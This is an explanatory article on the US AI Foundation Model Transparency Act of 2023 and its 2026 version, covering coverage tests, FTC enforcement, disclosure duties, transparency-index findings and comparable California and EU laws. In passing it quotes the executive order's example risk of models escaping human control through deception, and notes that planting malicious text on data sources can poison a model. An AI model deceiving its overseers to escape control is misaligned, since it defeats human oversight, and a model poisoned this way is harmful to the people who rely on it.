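# The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2023 (H.R. 6881)

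## What the bill was and who wanted it

Representatives Don Beyer of Virginia and Anna Eshoo of California, both Democrats, introduced the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2023* (H.R. 6881) in the US House of Representatives on 22 December 2023. The bill would have directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to write binding rules on what developers of large, general-purpose AI models must tell the Commission and the public about a model's training data, testing, risks and limitations. It was referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee the same day. Almost a year later, the *GAPP AI Bills Report* (2024), a tracking list kept by the performers' union SAG-AFTRA, still gave that referral as the latest action. The bill never left committee, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. In March 2026 Beyer introduced a rewritten version, H.R. 8094, which the office of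 Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026), a co-sponsor, presented as bipartisan.

### Models, data and agencies

A foundation model is an AI model that learns from broad data and can be used for many different tasks. Unlike a spam filter, which does one job, the model behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT can summarise a contract, write software and answer a medical question. Other companies can also build their own products on it, so one developer's choices about data affect many people who have never dealt with that developer.

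Training data is the text, images, sound or other material a model learns from. During training, software adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model gets good at a task such as predicting the next word of a passage. The finished model is a very large set of numbers and doesn't include a list of its sources. Outsiders can sometimes get it to reproduce a memorised passage, but they have no general way to reconstruct the full list of sources from the model. They need the developer's records for that, which is why the sponsors wanted a disclosure rule and not merely access to the models.

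Inference is the stage after training, when someone runs the model to get an answer. A user who types in a medical question gives that information to the company, which may keep it and may train later models on it. The bill therefore included data collection during inference among the subjects of the FTC's rules.

The FTC enforces federal consumer protection and competition law and can take companies to court. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the federal standards agency. It publishes technical guidance, including a framework for managing AI risks, but does not regulate companies. The bill directed the FTC to write and enforce the rules and to consult NIST, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and the Register of Copyrights. It included the Register, an unusual adviser on a consumer protection rule, because copyright was one of its two main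 concerns.

### The problem the sponsors named

The bill opened with findings, the statement of reasons that often begins American legislation, and the first of these concerned lawsuits. In *Doe 1 v. GitHub*, anonymous programmers sued the code-hosting site GitHub over Copilot, a programming assistant, alleging that it reproduced their code without the credit that open-source licences require. Getty Images, the photo agency, was suing Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. The illustrator Sarah Andersen and other artists had sued Stability AI separately. Five days after the bill's introduction, The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles, as Nextgov reported in *Bill sets transparency standards for AI models, including use of copyrighted material*.

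Some copyright owners were already suing without a disclosure law, but they had clues that their work had been used. Getty, for example, could point to garbled versions of its own watermark in generated pictures. A novelist or session musician usually has nothing of the kind, and without some evidence of copying it is hard to know whether a claim is worth bringing. In a press release carried by the Falls Church News-Press (2023), the sponsors said more information would help owners decide whether to consider acting. The bill took no position on whether training on copyrighted work is lawful. Its findings also stated that disclosure should not compromise developers' own intellectual property, and the bill left the FTC to work out how to require disclosure without doing so.

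The other half of the case for the bill concerned wrong and biased answers. The findings cited "countless instances" of inaccurate, imprecise or biased output, and named facial recognition, health, loans and housing as areas of concern. Beyer worried that a skewed model could lead to a rejected loan application or a faulty medical decision, and that users had no way to judge whether to trust a model for a given purpose.

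This part of the findings is weaker than the part on copyright and cites no cases or studies. Facial recognition is a poor fit because those systems usually do one narrow job, while the bill's definition required a model to be applicable across a wide range of contexts. The findings also list "a lack of disclosures" among the causes of bad output. Secrecy makes bias harder for outsiders to trace and easier for a lender or hospital to overlook, but it does not by itself make a model biased. The press release more carefully attributes bias to limits in the data or the training.

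Beyer also described foundation models as a "black box" whose particular responses are hard to explain. Developers often cannot say why a model produced a given sentence, and no disclosure rule would change that. But the phrase also covers information that developers had and chose to withhold, which the bill could require them to disclose.

### Measuring the secrecy

Two months before the bill, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) measured how much developers withheld. It scored ten major developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators, giving one point for each specific thing a developer disclosed. In that edition, 32 indicators dealt with what goes into a model (data, human labour, computing power), 33 with the model itself (size, capabilities, risks, tests) and 35 with its distribution and use. The researchers scored each company on one flagship model,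 using only public information, and let the companies contest the results before publication, which eight of the ten did.

The average score was 37 out of 100. Meta scored highest with 54 and Amazon lowest with 12. On the indicators most relevant to the lawsuits, no company earned a point for disclosing who created its data, the data's copyright or licence status, or what it did to limit copyright problems. OpenAI had stated in its technical report on GPT-4 that it would give no details of how it built the dataset. But for 82 of the 100 indicators, at least one developer disclosed enough to score, so most of the disclosures were evidently possible for at least one company.

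The average then rose to 58 in 2024 and fell to 40 in 2025. The three averages don't measure quite the same thing, so the changes don't necessarily show that transparency improved and then declined.

In *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) kept the same indicators but asked companies to submit reports instead of searching for the information themselves. Fourteen of the nineteen companies they approached agreed. On average, a company's report contained previously unpublished information on 16.6 indicators. Much of the 21-point rise therefore came from asking companies for information. This was still a real gain in transparency, because the team published the reports, and all eight developers scored in both years improved. But copyright status remained opaque across most of the industry.

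*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) rewrote the indicators, adding questions about how companies acquire data and use what their customers type. According to the project's web page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Stanford CRFM, 2025), the team also made several indicators harder to satisfy. Only 30 per cent of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, compared with 74 per cent the year before, and the researchers gathered the information themselves for six of the thirteen companies they scored. Four of the thirteen were new: Alibaba scored 26, DeepSeek 32, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. The other nine averaged about 49, so the newcomers account for a good part of the drop in the average score from 58.

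Some of the decline is surely real, though. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that the company published no technical report for its Llama 4 model. According to Wan and colleagues, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

The more useful finding for the bill's purposes is that training data was among the most opaque subjects in all three editions, even though the indicators and participating companies changed. IBM, which scored 95 in the 2025 edition, was the only company to describe its training data in enough detail for outsiders to replicate it. Its example makes it difficult to argue that such disclosure is impossible, but IBM sells mainly to other businesses, so it does not prove that a consumer chatbot company could do the same without any disadvantage.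 The December 2025 figures are the latest, as no 2026 edition had appeared by early December 2026.

Wan and colleagues count the bill among the policy efforts that incorporated the 2023 index. The bill's text does not mention the index, but both cover the size of the training data, its labelling, computing power and test results. In *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024), members of the index team proposed a standard reporting format based on the 100 indicators and criticised government transparency requirements for often lacking precision. They described the bill as building on President Biden's executive order of October 2023. As Nextgov summarised it, that order required companies to notify the government when they trained models that posed serious risks to national security, the economy or public health; the bill would have added disclosure to the public.

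### The sponsors and their allies

Beyer and Eshoo were well placed to introduce such a bill. Eshoo was co-chair of the bipartisan Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus, and Beyer was its vice chair. Beyer had served eight years on the House science committee and was studying part-time for a master's degree in machine learning at George Mason University, partly to inform his work in Congress. He later joined the House's bipartisan task force on AI, and by 2026 he was co-chair of the caucus, as FedScoop noted in *Lawmakers want FTC to take on 'black box' AI foundation models*. The bill had no Republican sponsors when it was introduced.

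Of the two sponsors, Beyer talked mostly about users, who would learn how a company had built a model and could decide how much to rely on it. Eshoo gave equal weight to users and the FTC, which would gain information it needed to protect consumers. The bill provides for some information to go to the FTC and some to the public.

The bill's named supporters came from the creative industries. A May 2024 press release from Beyer's office, which ARLnow printed as *Beyer Bill Would Answer Questions About Possible Use Of Scarlett Johansson's Voice In AI*, listed endorsements from SAG-AFTRA, which represents actors and other performers; the Authors Guild, which represents writers; and Universal Music, one of the three major record companies.

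They explained most clearly why they wanted disclosure when they discussed related bills. The Authors Guild backed the Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act, which Representative Adam Schiff introduced in April 2024. The Guild's chief executive, Mary Rasenberger, said that the bill would let authors find out when a developer had used their work and "demand a license". A writer cannot negotiate a fee for a use she does not know about, and a developer has little reason to offer one. In later lobbying on Capitol Hill, the Guild went further and said that developers should get consent before training on copyrighted work, as well as disclose what they had already used.

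SAG-AFTRA took a similar position in California, where it sponsored a 2025 bill on copyrighted material in training data, which it presented as a response to concerns about transparency and consent (SAG-AFTRA, 2025). Universal, Sony and Warner supported the federal TRAIN Act, which would let rights holders subpoena a developer's training records if they suspected it had used their work (Music Business Worldwide, *Music industry backs new 'TRAIN Act' requiring transparency in materials used to train AI*).

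These other bills fit creators' needs more closely than H.R. 6881 did. Schiff's bill would have required a notice to the Register of Copyrights covering all the copyrighted works in a training dataset, and the TRAIN Act would have let an individual owner demand to know whether particular works were used. H.R. 6881 would have had the FTC consider requiring information "necessary to assist" copyright owners, but it did not specify how detailed that information had to be. A rule requiring developers to name their main sources would tell a novelist that a company had used a large collection of books, but it might not tell her whether hers was among them.

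A dispute over a voice in an OpenAI product prompted the May 2024 press release. The actress Scarlett Johansson had said that the voice, "Sky", sounded so much like hers that close friends could not tell the difference. OpenAI replied that it belonged to another professional actress. Beyer overstated the bill's effect when he said it "would ensure that those questions are answered". A disclosure rule could have required OpenAI to describe where its voice recordings came from, and a false description would have exposed the company to penalties. But the FTC would have decided whether the description had to identify individual performers.

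## Who would be covered, and how the rules would be made and enforced

H.R. 6881 would have required disclosures from a company only if it met two tests, one about its model and the other about how much people used that model. H.R. 8094, the 2026 version, rearranges these tests and sets much higher numerical thresholds, though it is not narrower in every respect.

### The two tests of 2023

The 2023 bill set five conditions that a model had to meet to count as a foundation model. It had to learn from broad data and be applicable across a wide range of contexts. It "generally" had to use self-supervision, which means learning by predicting hidden or missing pieces of data without needing people to label examples first, and "generally" had to contain at least one billion parameters. It also had to perform well, or be easy to modify so that it performed well, at tasks that could pose a serious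 risk to security, national economic security, or national public health or safety. A model capable of such tasks met this last condition even if it had filters that made it refuse dangerous requests. The bill did not assign anyone to decide in advance which models met the definition, so developers would have had to judge their own models, and the FTC could have disagreed.

The usage test would have been much easier to apply. A provider would have been a "covered entity" if its model produced more than 100,000 outputs a month or had more than 30,000 monthly users. Outputs could be text, images, video or audio, and both counts included use through another company's product. The user threshold would rarely have mattered, because a service whose users averaged four or more requests a month would have reached 100,000 outputs before it had 30,000 users.

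An image service that runs its own model and has 5,000 users, each making 25 pictures a month, would have only a sixth of the users in the bill's user threshold, but it would pass the usage test by producing 125,000 pictures a month. Whether it owed any disclosures would then depend on the model. If someone could easily adapt the model to produce convincing photographs of an attack that never happened, the FTC might argue that it could pose a serious risk to security. Otherwise, the service would owe nothing, even if it had 50 million users.

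That result fits poorly with the sponsors' concern about copyright. An image or music generator can learn from millions of protected works without posing any risk to national security or public health, and the bill would then do nothing for the artists suing its developer. Similarly, biased loan decisions can seriously harm the people refused, but it would be hard to call that a risk to "national economic security".

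The mismatch probably arose because the five parts follow, almost phrase for phrase, the definition of a "dual-use foundation model" in President Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The risk test suited the order because its reporting duties concerned national security. The order also gave three examples of such risks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding software flaws automatically; and escaping human control through deception. H.R. 6881 borrowed the test without the examples, which left developers and courts with less guidance on how to apply it.

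The bill also loosened the order's definition. The order's minimum, "at least tens of billions" of parameters, was at least ten times higher than the bill's and was not qualified by "generally". The bill also changed tasks that "pose" a serious risk to tasks that "could pose" one. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, but the 2026 bill keeps a number from it. Until the Secretary of Commerce set permanent conditions, the order's reporting duties applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic), or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

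### Small deployers

In a press release carried by the Falls Church News-Press, the sponsors promised that the bill would "protect small deployers and researchers" while seeking transparency from the "highest-impact" models. But H.R. 6881 contains no clause for small firms or researchers. The usage test would have exempted prototypes and laboratory experiments, but not a start-up with a few thousand customers who used its model heavily, or a university group whose free model attracted 30,000 visitors a month.

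The usage test could also cover very small companies, because the bill counts the model's outputs and users "in aggregate" rather than those of the company offering it. Suppose two people sell a tutoring app that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 and has ten customers. If the bill is read literally, they provide services from a model with millions of users, which makes them a covered entity if GPT-4 passes the risk test. The drafters may not have intended this, but nothing in the definition excludes it.

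The FTC could have softened these effects by raising either usage figure through a further rule, after consulting NIST and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. It would also have had to consider "alternative provisions" for open-source models and for models retrained or adapted from other models. But it would not have had to adopt any, and they would not have covered the tutoring app, which uses GPT-4 unchanged. The promise to small deployers therefore depended on the FTC's later choices and on a risk test whose limits were undefined.

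### Four routes to coverage in 2026

The *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (H.R. 8094) takes the risk test out of the definition of a foundation model. The definition still requires broad data, general usefulness and, generally, self-supervision and a billion parameters. A provider of such a model becomes a covered entity if any one of the following is true:

- the model has more than 10 million monthly users, including those who reach it through other companies;
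- it has more than 10 million monthly downloads, if people typically download it once and then use it;
- its training took more than 10²⁶ operations;
- it performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that could pose a significant risk to consumer protection, civil rights, security, the nation's economic security, or its public health or safety.

The new user threshold is 333 times the old one, and the number of outputs no longer matters. The image service with 5,000 users is no longer covered unless its model meets the risk condition. A music generator with 12 million users is covered without anyone having to argue that it affects national security, which suits the creative industries much better than the 2023 test did.

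Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* described the bill as applying to the companies creating the largest models, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. That description fits the three numerical thresholds well enough, but the risk condition is broader. It has no minimum number of users, requires only a "significant" risk where it used to require a "serious" one, and now also lists consumer protection and civil rights. A capable chatbot that gives financial advice or sorts job applications could plausibly meet it. The 2023 bill would not have covered a company whose model had 200 users and few outputs, whatever the model could do, but the 2026 bill might. The law firm Alston & Bird summarises the condition as covering models that pose significant risks, but the actual wording, "could pose" and "could be easily modified", is considerably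 broader.

The FTC may adjust the thresholds by rule, but the clause that gives it this power contains a mistake. It still mentions the number of "monthly output instances", which the drafters had removed, and its cross-reference now points to the risk condition, which has no number to adjust. The FTC would clearly have the power to change the figures for users, downloads and computing, but its power to narrow the risk condition, the vaguest of the four, would be less clear.

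### Does 10²⁶ still catch the leading models?

Evidence published in December 2026 suggests that the computing threshold would miss many of them. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. These included some models that advanced the frontier. Kaplan attributed the low operation counts to rapid progress in algorithms, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), and argued that computing power has become a poor guide to what a model can do.

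Anthropic's figure can fairly be compared with the threshold in H.R. 8094. The bill counts a developer's fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which follow the main training run, and Anthropic's figure includes that later training too, as backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A commenter there added that the word "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to exceed the threshold. The 2026 bill imposes its duties company by company, so if a single model makes Anthropic a covered entity, the FTC's rules must require information about "each foundation model provided by the entity", including the smaller ones.

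Anthropic would probably be covered because of how many people use Claude or what Claude can do. The bill's coverage is weakest for a new developer with an efficient model. H.R. 8094 directs the FTC to require transparency before a model's commercial release, when it has no paying users and perhaps no downloads, so only the criteria for computing power and risk can apply. If training took 4 × 10²⁵ operations, coverage depends on whether the model could pose a significant risk, and the developer has an obvious interest in deciding that it could not.

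One remedy is to lower the threshold. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said a threshold of 10²⁶ alone could miss capable models and that the company had recommended 10²⁵ since June 2026. He expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he believes it trains more efficiently. The investor David Sacks objected that the same figure in another draft bill would eventually cover start-ups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). If algorithms keep improving, a lower threshold will also go out of date, and the FTC would need another rulemaking for each correction.

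### Open-source models and small firms

The 2023 bill directed the FTC only to consider different treatment for open-source models. H.R. 8094 exempts any "fully open-source model" from the rules but does not define the phrase.

The effect of the exemption depends heavily on how "fully" is defined. Many developers let anyone download a model's weights (another word for its parameters) but keep the training data and the software that prepared it to themselves. If releasing the weights is enough, a developer can avoid the disclosure duties while withholding the information the bill is about. DeepSeek and Alibaba offer weights for download, and both scored poorly in the 2025 transparency index. If "fully" means that the data and code must be public as well, the public loses little information through the exemption, because the developer has already disclosed most of what the FTC would ask for.

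The stricter reading seems better. The bill sets a threshold for models that people download, most of which have public weights. If all models with public weights were exempt, that threshold would apply to almost no models. Still, a developer facing penalties would surely argue for the looser reading, and the bill could have settled the question with a one-sentence definition.

Rep. Sara Jacobs's office repeated the promise to protect small deployers in 2026, and this time the bill has provisions to support it. The FTC and NIST would publish sample guidance and a template for small businesses and for firms less than a year old. Each of these firms would get one three-month grace period without penalties, during which a technically qualified FTC representative would meet with the firm several times. The FTC would also maintain a web page with recommendations for developers that fall outside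 the rules.

H.R. 8094 could still cover small businesses despite its threshold of 10 million users because, like the earlier bill, it counts the model's users rather than the company's. Read literally, it still covers the two people with the tutoring app, though their duties would now be light. A company that builds on another covered model, including through a programming interface (a connection that lets one company's software send requests to another's model), must link to the original developer's disclosures and report any significant changes of its own. The tutoring app makes no changes, so its owners would need to provide little more than the link. The bill does not say what they must do if the original developer has not complied with the rules.

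The three-month grace period begins when a firm "becomes a covered entity", which for a firm that already meets the definition is presumably the day the bill becomes law. The period would then end while the FTC was still writing the rules, so only firms that reached a threshold later would get much benefit. The drafters could have avoided this flaw by starting the period on the day the rules apply.

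### Making the rules

Both bills direct the FTC to use notice-and-comment rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a draft rule, takes public comments and then issues a final version that binds companies. This is quicker than the procedure the FTC Act usually requires for rules on unfair or deceptive practices, which adds an earlier round of notice and an opportunity for hearings.

| | H.R. 6881 (2023) | H.R. 8094 (2026) |
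|---|---|---|
| FTC issues the rules | Within 9 months of enactment | Within 1 year of enactment |
| Rules begin to apply | 90 days after the FTC issues them | 90 days after the FTC issues them |
| Review of the rules | Within 2 years, then at least yearly | Within 1 year, then yearly |
| Report to Congress | Within 2 years of enactment | Within 1 year of enactment |
| Authorised funding | $10 million for fiscal year 2025, then $3 million a year | None |

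Under the 2023 bill, companies would have had to comply about a year after enactment. The FTC would have had nine months to issue the rule, which is not long for a contested technical rule, given that it would also have had to write guidance and consult standards bodies, companies, academics and advocates for civil rights and consumers. The 2026 bill gives the FTC three more months. It also drops the Register of Copyrights from the list of officials the FTC must consult and adds the Secretary of Commerce.

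The 2026 drafters made a mistake with the deadline for the report to Congress. The report must cover the "establishment, implementation, and enforcement" of the rules, but it is due on the same day as the rules. If the FTC took the full year to write them, it would have to report on their enforcement 90 days before any company had to follow them. The 2023 bill set the report's deadline about a year after the rules took effect, which would have given the FTC time to enforce them first.

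The 2023 bill authorised $10 million, but Congress would still have had to provide the money in a separate spending law. The 2026 bill omits the authorisation, although Congress could still fund the work. The newer bill also gives the FTC more to do, including the meetings with small firms and an earlier first review. Without extra money, the agency would have to take staff from its other work.

### Penalties and the FTC's reach

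Both bills treat a breach of the disclosure rules as a breach of an FTC trade rule on unfair or deceptive practices, and neither sets its own fines. The FTC generally cannot obtain a civil penalty for a company's first unfair or deceptive act unless the act also breaks a rule or a specific statute. The bills would therefore let the FTC ask a court for a penalty for each violation of the disclosure rules.

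The maximum civil penalty is currently $53,088 per violation, according to *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025) in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. The FTC raised it from $51,744 in January 2025. Agencies normally adjust these amounts for inflation every year, but they kept the 2025 levels in 2026 because there was no cost-of-living adjustment, as the Federal Maritime Commission explained in the Federal Register (2026). This is the most the FTC can seek per violation in litigation, according to the National Law Review's *How the FTC Calculates Monetary Civil Penalties for Rule Violations* (2026), and courts can award less.

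The total penalty depends on the number of violations, and the FTC Act treats each day of a continuing failure to comply as a separate violation. A developer that withheld one required disclosure for a year could therefore face up to 365 × $53,088, or about $19.4 million. A leading AI company could easily pay that, but it might force a start-up to close. The FTC Act requires courts to consider a company's ability to pay, and the FTC must show that the company knew, or should have known, that the rule prohibited its conduct. Neither bill gives users or copyright owners a right to sue over a missing disclosure, so a novelist who suspected a breach could only complain to the FTC.

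H.R. 8094 adds a small protection for companies by requiring the FTC to tell a company that it is a covered entity at least 14 days before taking enforcement action. The clause concerns whether the bill applies to a company, although FedScoop described it as notice to companies found in violation. It gives companies no right to avoid a penalty by correcting a violation. The notice would be most useful to developers covered only by the risk condition, who might not know they were covered.

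Both bills would also let the FTC enforce the disclosure rules against nonprofit organisations and common carriers, such as telephone companies, which must serve the public on equal terms. The agency normally has no authority over common carriers or most nonprofits. The nonprofit provision is more important, because universities and charitable research institutes also build foundation models, and a company could otherwise try to avoid the rules by offering its model through a nonprofit arm. Banks would remain outside the FTC's authority, so a bank that built and offered its own foundation model would not have to make the disclosures, even though Beyer's favourite example of harm was a rejected loan. If a bank bought its model from a technology company, the FTC could still enforce the rules against that company.

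## What developers would have to disclose

H.R. 6881 would have required the FTC to write a rule on training data, model documentation, data collection during inference and the operation of models. The bill listed eight kinds of information that the agency "shall consider" requiring, along with anything else it found necessary. The FTC could have considered any of these items, left it out, and still obeyed the law. A court could have checked whether the agency had given the item proper thought, but could not simply have ordered the agency to include it. Beyer's office described a firmer requirement in a May 2024 press release carried by ARLnow, which said that his bill would "direct companies to provide" information about training data and training methods.

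### The 2023 list

The first item was the sources of the training data, including personal data and the information that copyright owners and data licence holders would need to enforce their rights. It also covered whether and how the developer collects and keeps data during inference, when people are using the model.

The next three items concerned the training data. The FTC would have considered requiring developers to describe its size and composition, including languages and broad demographic information. A hospital with many Spanish-speaking patients, for example, might learn that a model had been trained on very little Spanish. Developers might also have had to explain how they edited or filtered the data, since a filter meant to remove pornography can also remove pages about sexual health. The third item was how developers checked that the labels were right. If labellers reward confident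 medical answers whether or not they are correct, the model will learn to sound confident.

The FTC would also have considered requiring companies to disclose a model's intended purposes, foreseen limitations and risks, version, release date and past edits. Companies might also have had to disclose the computing power used to train and run the model, and their efforts to follow NIST's AI Risk Management Framework or a similar federally approved standard. The framework would have remained voluntary under the bill, and a company that had made no effort to follow it could have complied by disclosing that.

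The most ambitious item was test results, which covered a model's performance on standard benchmarks and its precautions in ten sensitive areas: health, biological or chemical synthesis, cybersecurity, elections, policing, loans, education, hiring, public services, and information about vulnerable groups. Companies could run the tests themselves or use an auditor. The bill did not name any tests or set rules for reporting them, and without such rules, even accurate scores can make a misleading comparison. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* gives the example of Google's published comparison of its Gemini model with GPT-4 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. Google gave Gemini 32 worked examples and prompted it to reason step by step, while GPT-4's score came from a test with five examples and no such prompting.

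### What the public would see

Under both bills, the FTC would decide which information companies must publish and which they must send only to the agency. Companies would post the public information on their own websites, and the FTC would display substantially similar information on a central site. Both bills require the central site to provide this information in a machine-readable format, so a researcher could compare fifty models with a short program instead of searching fifty company websites.

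The 2023 bill gave the FTC no test for separating public from confidential information. H.R. 8094 gives some guidance by allowing sensitive or personally identifiable information, and anything that would compromise a model's cybersecurity, to go to the FTC without being made public. H.R. 8094 also requires the company's own page to be readable by ordinary consumers.

### What changed in 2026

H.R. 8094 replaces "shall consider" with "shall include", so the FTC would have to require every item on the new list. That list would require less disclosure about training data and more about what happens after release.

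| Subject | 2023 bill: FTC must consider | 2026 bill: FTC must require |
|---|---|---|
| Data sources | Sources, including personal data | A "sufficiently detailed summary" of sources and collection methods |
| Copyright | Information to help owners enforce their rights | No provision |
| Filtering and labelling | How the developer filtered and labelled data, and checked the labels | A description of data governance procedures |
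| Model details | Purposes, limits, risks, version, release date, past edits | The same, plus the knowledge cutoff date and incident procedures |
| Supported languages | No provision | A list of languages, or information about them |
| Standards | NIST's framework or a similar approved standard | Either of these, or a company's model specification |
| Sensitive areas in testing | Ten | Twelve |

The 2026 bill does not contain the word "copyright". A summary of sources could still help a copyright owner, but the bill would not instruct the FTC to make it detailed enough for that purpose. The Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act and the TRAIN Act go much further, the first through notices of individual works and the second through subpoenas.

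The knowledge cutoff date is the date after which a model has no training data. It is easy to disclose and useful to anyone asking about a recent change, such as a tax rule that changed last month. The new item on incidents requires a company to describe how it monitors and responds to them, but not to report them. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* notes that Canada's voluntary code goes further and asks developers to maintain a database of reported incidents.

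A model specification is a developer's document setting out how its model should behave. The new wording on standards would let a company describe how well its model follows the company's own specification and leave out NIST's framework. That would tell users something useful about the model's intended behaviour, but it would not give them a common standard for comparing companies.

The testing list now includes national security and threats to critical infrastructure, and lists housing alongside loans. It replaces biological or chemical synthesis with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. The examples of vulnerable groups are now minors and seniors instead of children and protected classes.

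The FTC would also have to let companies comply through a larger document such as a system card or model card, in which a developer describes a model's purpose, tests, limits and risks. Many companies already publish these, so they wouldn't have to write the same information twice. The card would still have to contain whatever the FTC required. This matters because companies fill in cards unevenly. Meta's card for its Llama 2 model, for example, had most of the headings in the original model-card proposal but left several of the detailed questions unanswered, according to *Foundation Model Transparency Reports*.

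### Redactions and trade secrets

The 2026 bill lets companies redact information to protect their own security or the model's, to protect public safety or national security, or to comply with federal law. They must identify each redaction and briefly justify it. A company could reasonably withhold the details of a test showing how a model helps someone make a pathogen. But it could withhold them from the FTC as well as the public, because the redaction clause also covers submissions to the agency. The bill doesn't require the FTC to approve redactions in advance.

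Neither bill mentions trade secrets. The 2023 bill referred to developers' intellectual property only in its findings, which do not create an exemption. The 2026 bill has no findings and does not list commercial confidentiality as a ground for redaction. An argument that developers must redact to comply with federal trade secret law looks weak, because that law lets owners sue people who steal their secrets but does not forbid owners from revealing them. A developer could better justify redaction on security grounds, because someone who knows which websites supply a model's data can endanger the model by planting false or malicious text on them.

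Information sent only to the FTC would have more protection, since the FTC Act bars the agency from publishing trade secrets. Protection for information made public would depend on how much detail the FTC required. A rival could learn a lot from a list of datasets and each one's share of the training data, but little from a statement that the model was trained on books and websites.

### The bill against other policies

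In February 2024, *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* compared the 2023 bill and five other policies with the 100 indicators of the Foundation Model Transparency Index. One annotator read each policy and marked the indicators that its disclosure requirements addressed. The EU's AI Act matched 30, the bill 20, the G7's code of conduct 12, Canada's code 9, the White House's voluntary commitments 7 and President Biden's executive order 5. (The paper gives an average of 10, but these figures average about 14.)

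The bill did best on what goes into a model, with 10 matches to the EU's 9, while three of the six policies had none. However, the count includes items that the FTC only had to consider, not require. The FTC's rules might therefore have had all 20 matches or far fewer, depending on how willing the agency was to require them. Counted the same way, the 2026 text would probably lose the matches for copyrighted data, data licences and personal information, but the FTC would have to act on the rest.

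The researchers' main complaint applies to both versions. They found that government policies did not specify how precisely developers must report quantities, how they must report evaluations, or how the rules should differ for text, images and sound. A company can answer a vague question truthfully while disclosing little, and two laws now in force have given companies the chance to do so.

### California's results

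Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 (*Civil Code section 3111*) has required developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets. The summary must cover twelve topics, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). They include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, whether the data is protected by copyright, and whether the developer bought or licensed it. The law applies to developers of any size.

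OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in fewer than 300 words and names no datasets. It lists the sources as public data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic (AI-generated) data. It gives the amount as "trillions of tokens" (a token is a word or piece of a word). OpenAI states that it uses both data that may be protected by copyright and data in the public domain, which is true of almost any large collection of text and does not tell a novelist whether her books were used.

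Like OpenAI's disclosure, xAI's names only broad groups of sources, as Popular AI noted. Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, argued from the style of Anthropic's document that a chatbot had written it, and that the company and its peers were not taking the law seriously. Style is poor evidence about accuracy, but the complaint about effort is fair if the document gives little detail. The law firm Goodwin (2026) observed that many developers had been waiting to see what the leading companies published and would probably base their own disclosures on it, so vague disclosures may become the norm.

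AB 2013 also has no penalty of its own. According to Popular AI, a legislative analysis identified California's Unfair Competition Law as the likely means of enforcement, and the state's Justice Department has requested money to monitor compliance. The federal bills would provide a clearer means of enforcement through FTC penalties.

xAI sued California in December 2025, arguing that the law violated its right to free speech and would force it to reveal trade secrets. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend enforcement while the case continued, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win, as Brittain (2026), in *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law*, reported. The judge treated the disclosures as probably commercial speech, which the government can regulate more easily than political speech. He found the trade secret claim too abstract, according to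 PPC Land, but accepted that xAI faced a credible threat of enforcement because the state would not rule it out.

The company appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 18 November 2026. xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals which data to collect. California replies that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) adds, in support of the state, that disclosure helps people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens. The court had not ruled by 28 November, and AB 2013 remained in force. The decision will matter to H.R. 8094 because the First Amendment limits both federal and state disclosure rules. California's best defence is that its law requires only general descriptions, but this comes close to conceding that the law gives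 copyright owners little help.

### Europe's results

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content, a phrase also used in H.R. 8094. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides a standard form with separate parts for public datasets, private datasets, material collected from websites, user data and synthetic data. Companies must list the top 10 per cent of the domain names they collected from, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that it was unclear whether they should rank text, images and other material separately or together.

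The duty took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models, but enforcement began only a year later. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that an exhaustive search five months after the duty took effect found only five summaries. Many major providers had released updated models without publishing one.

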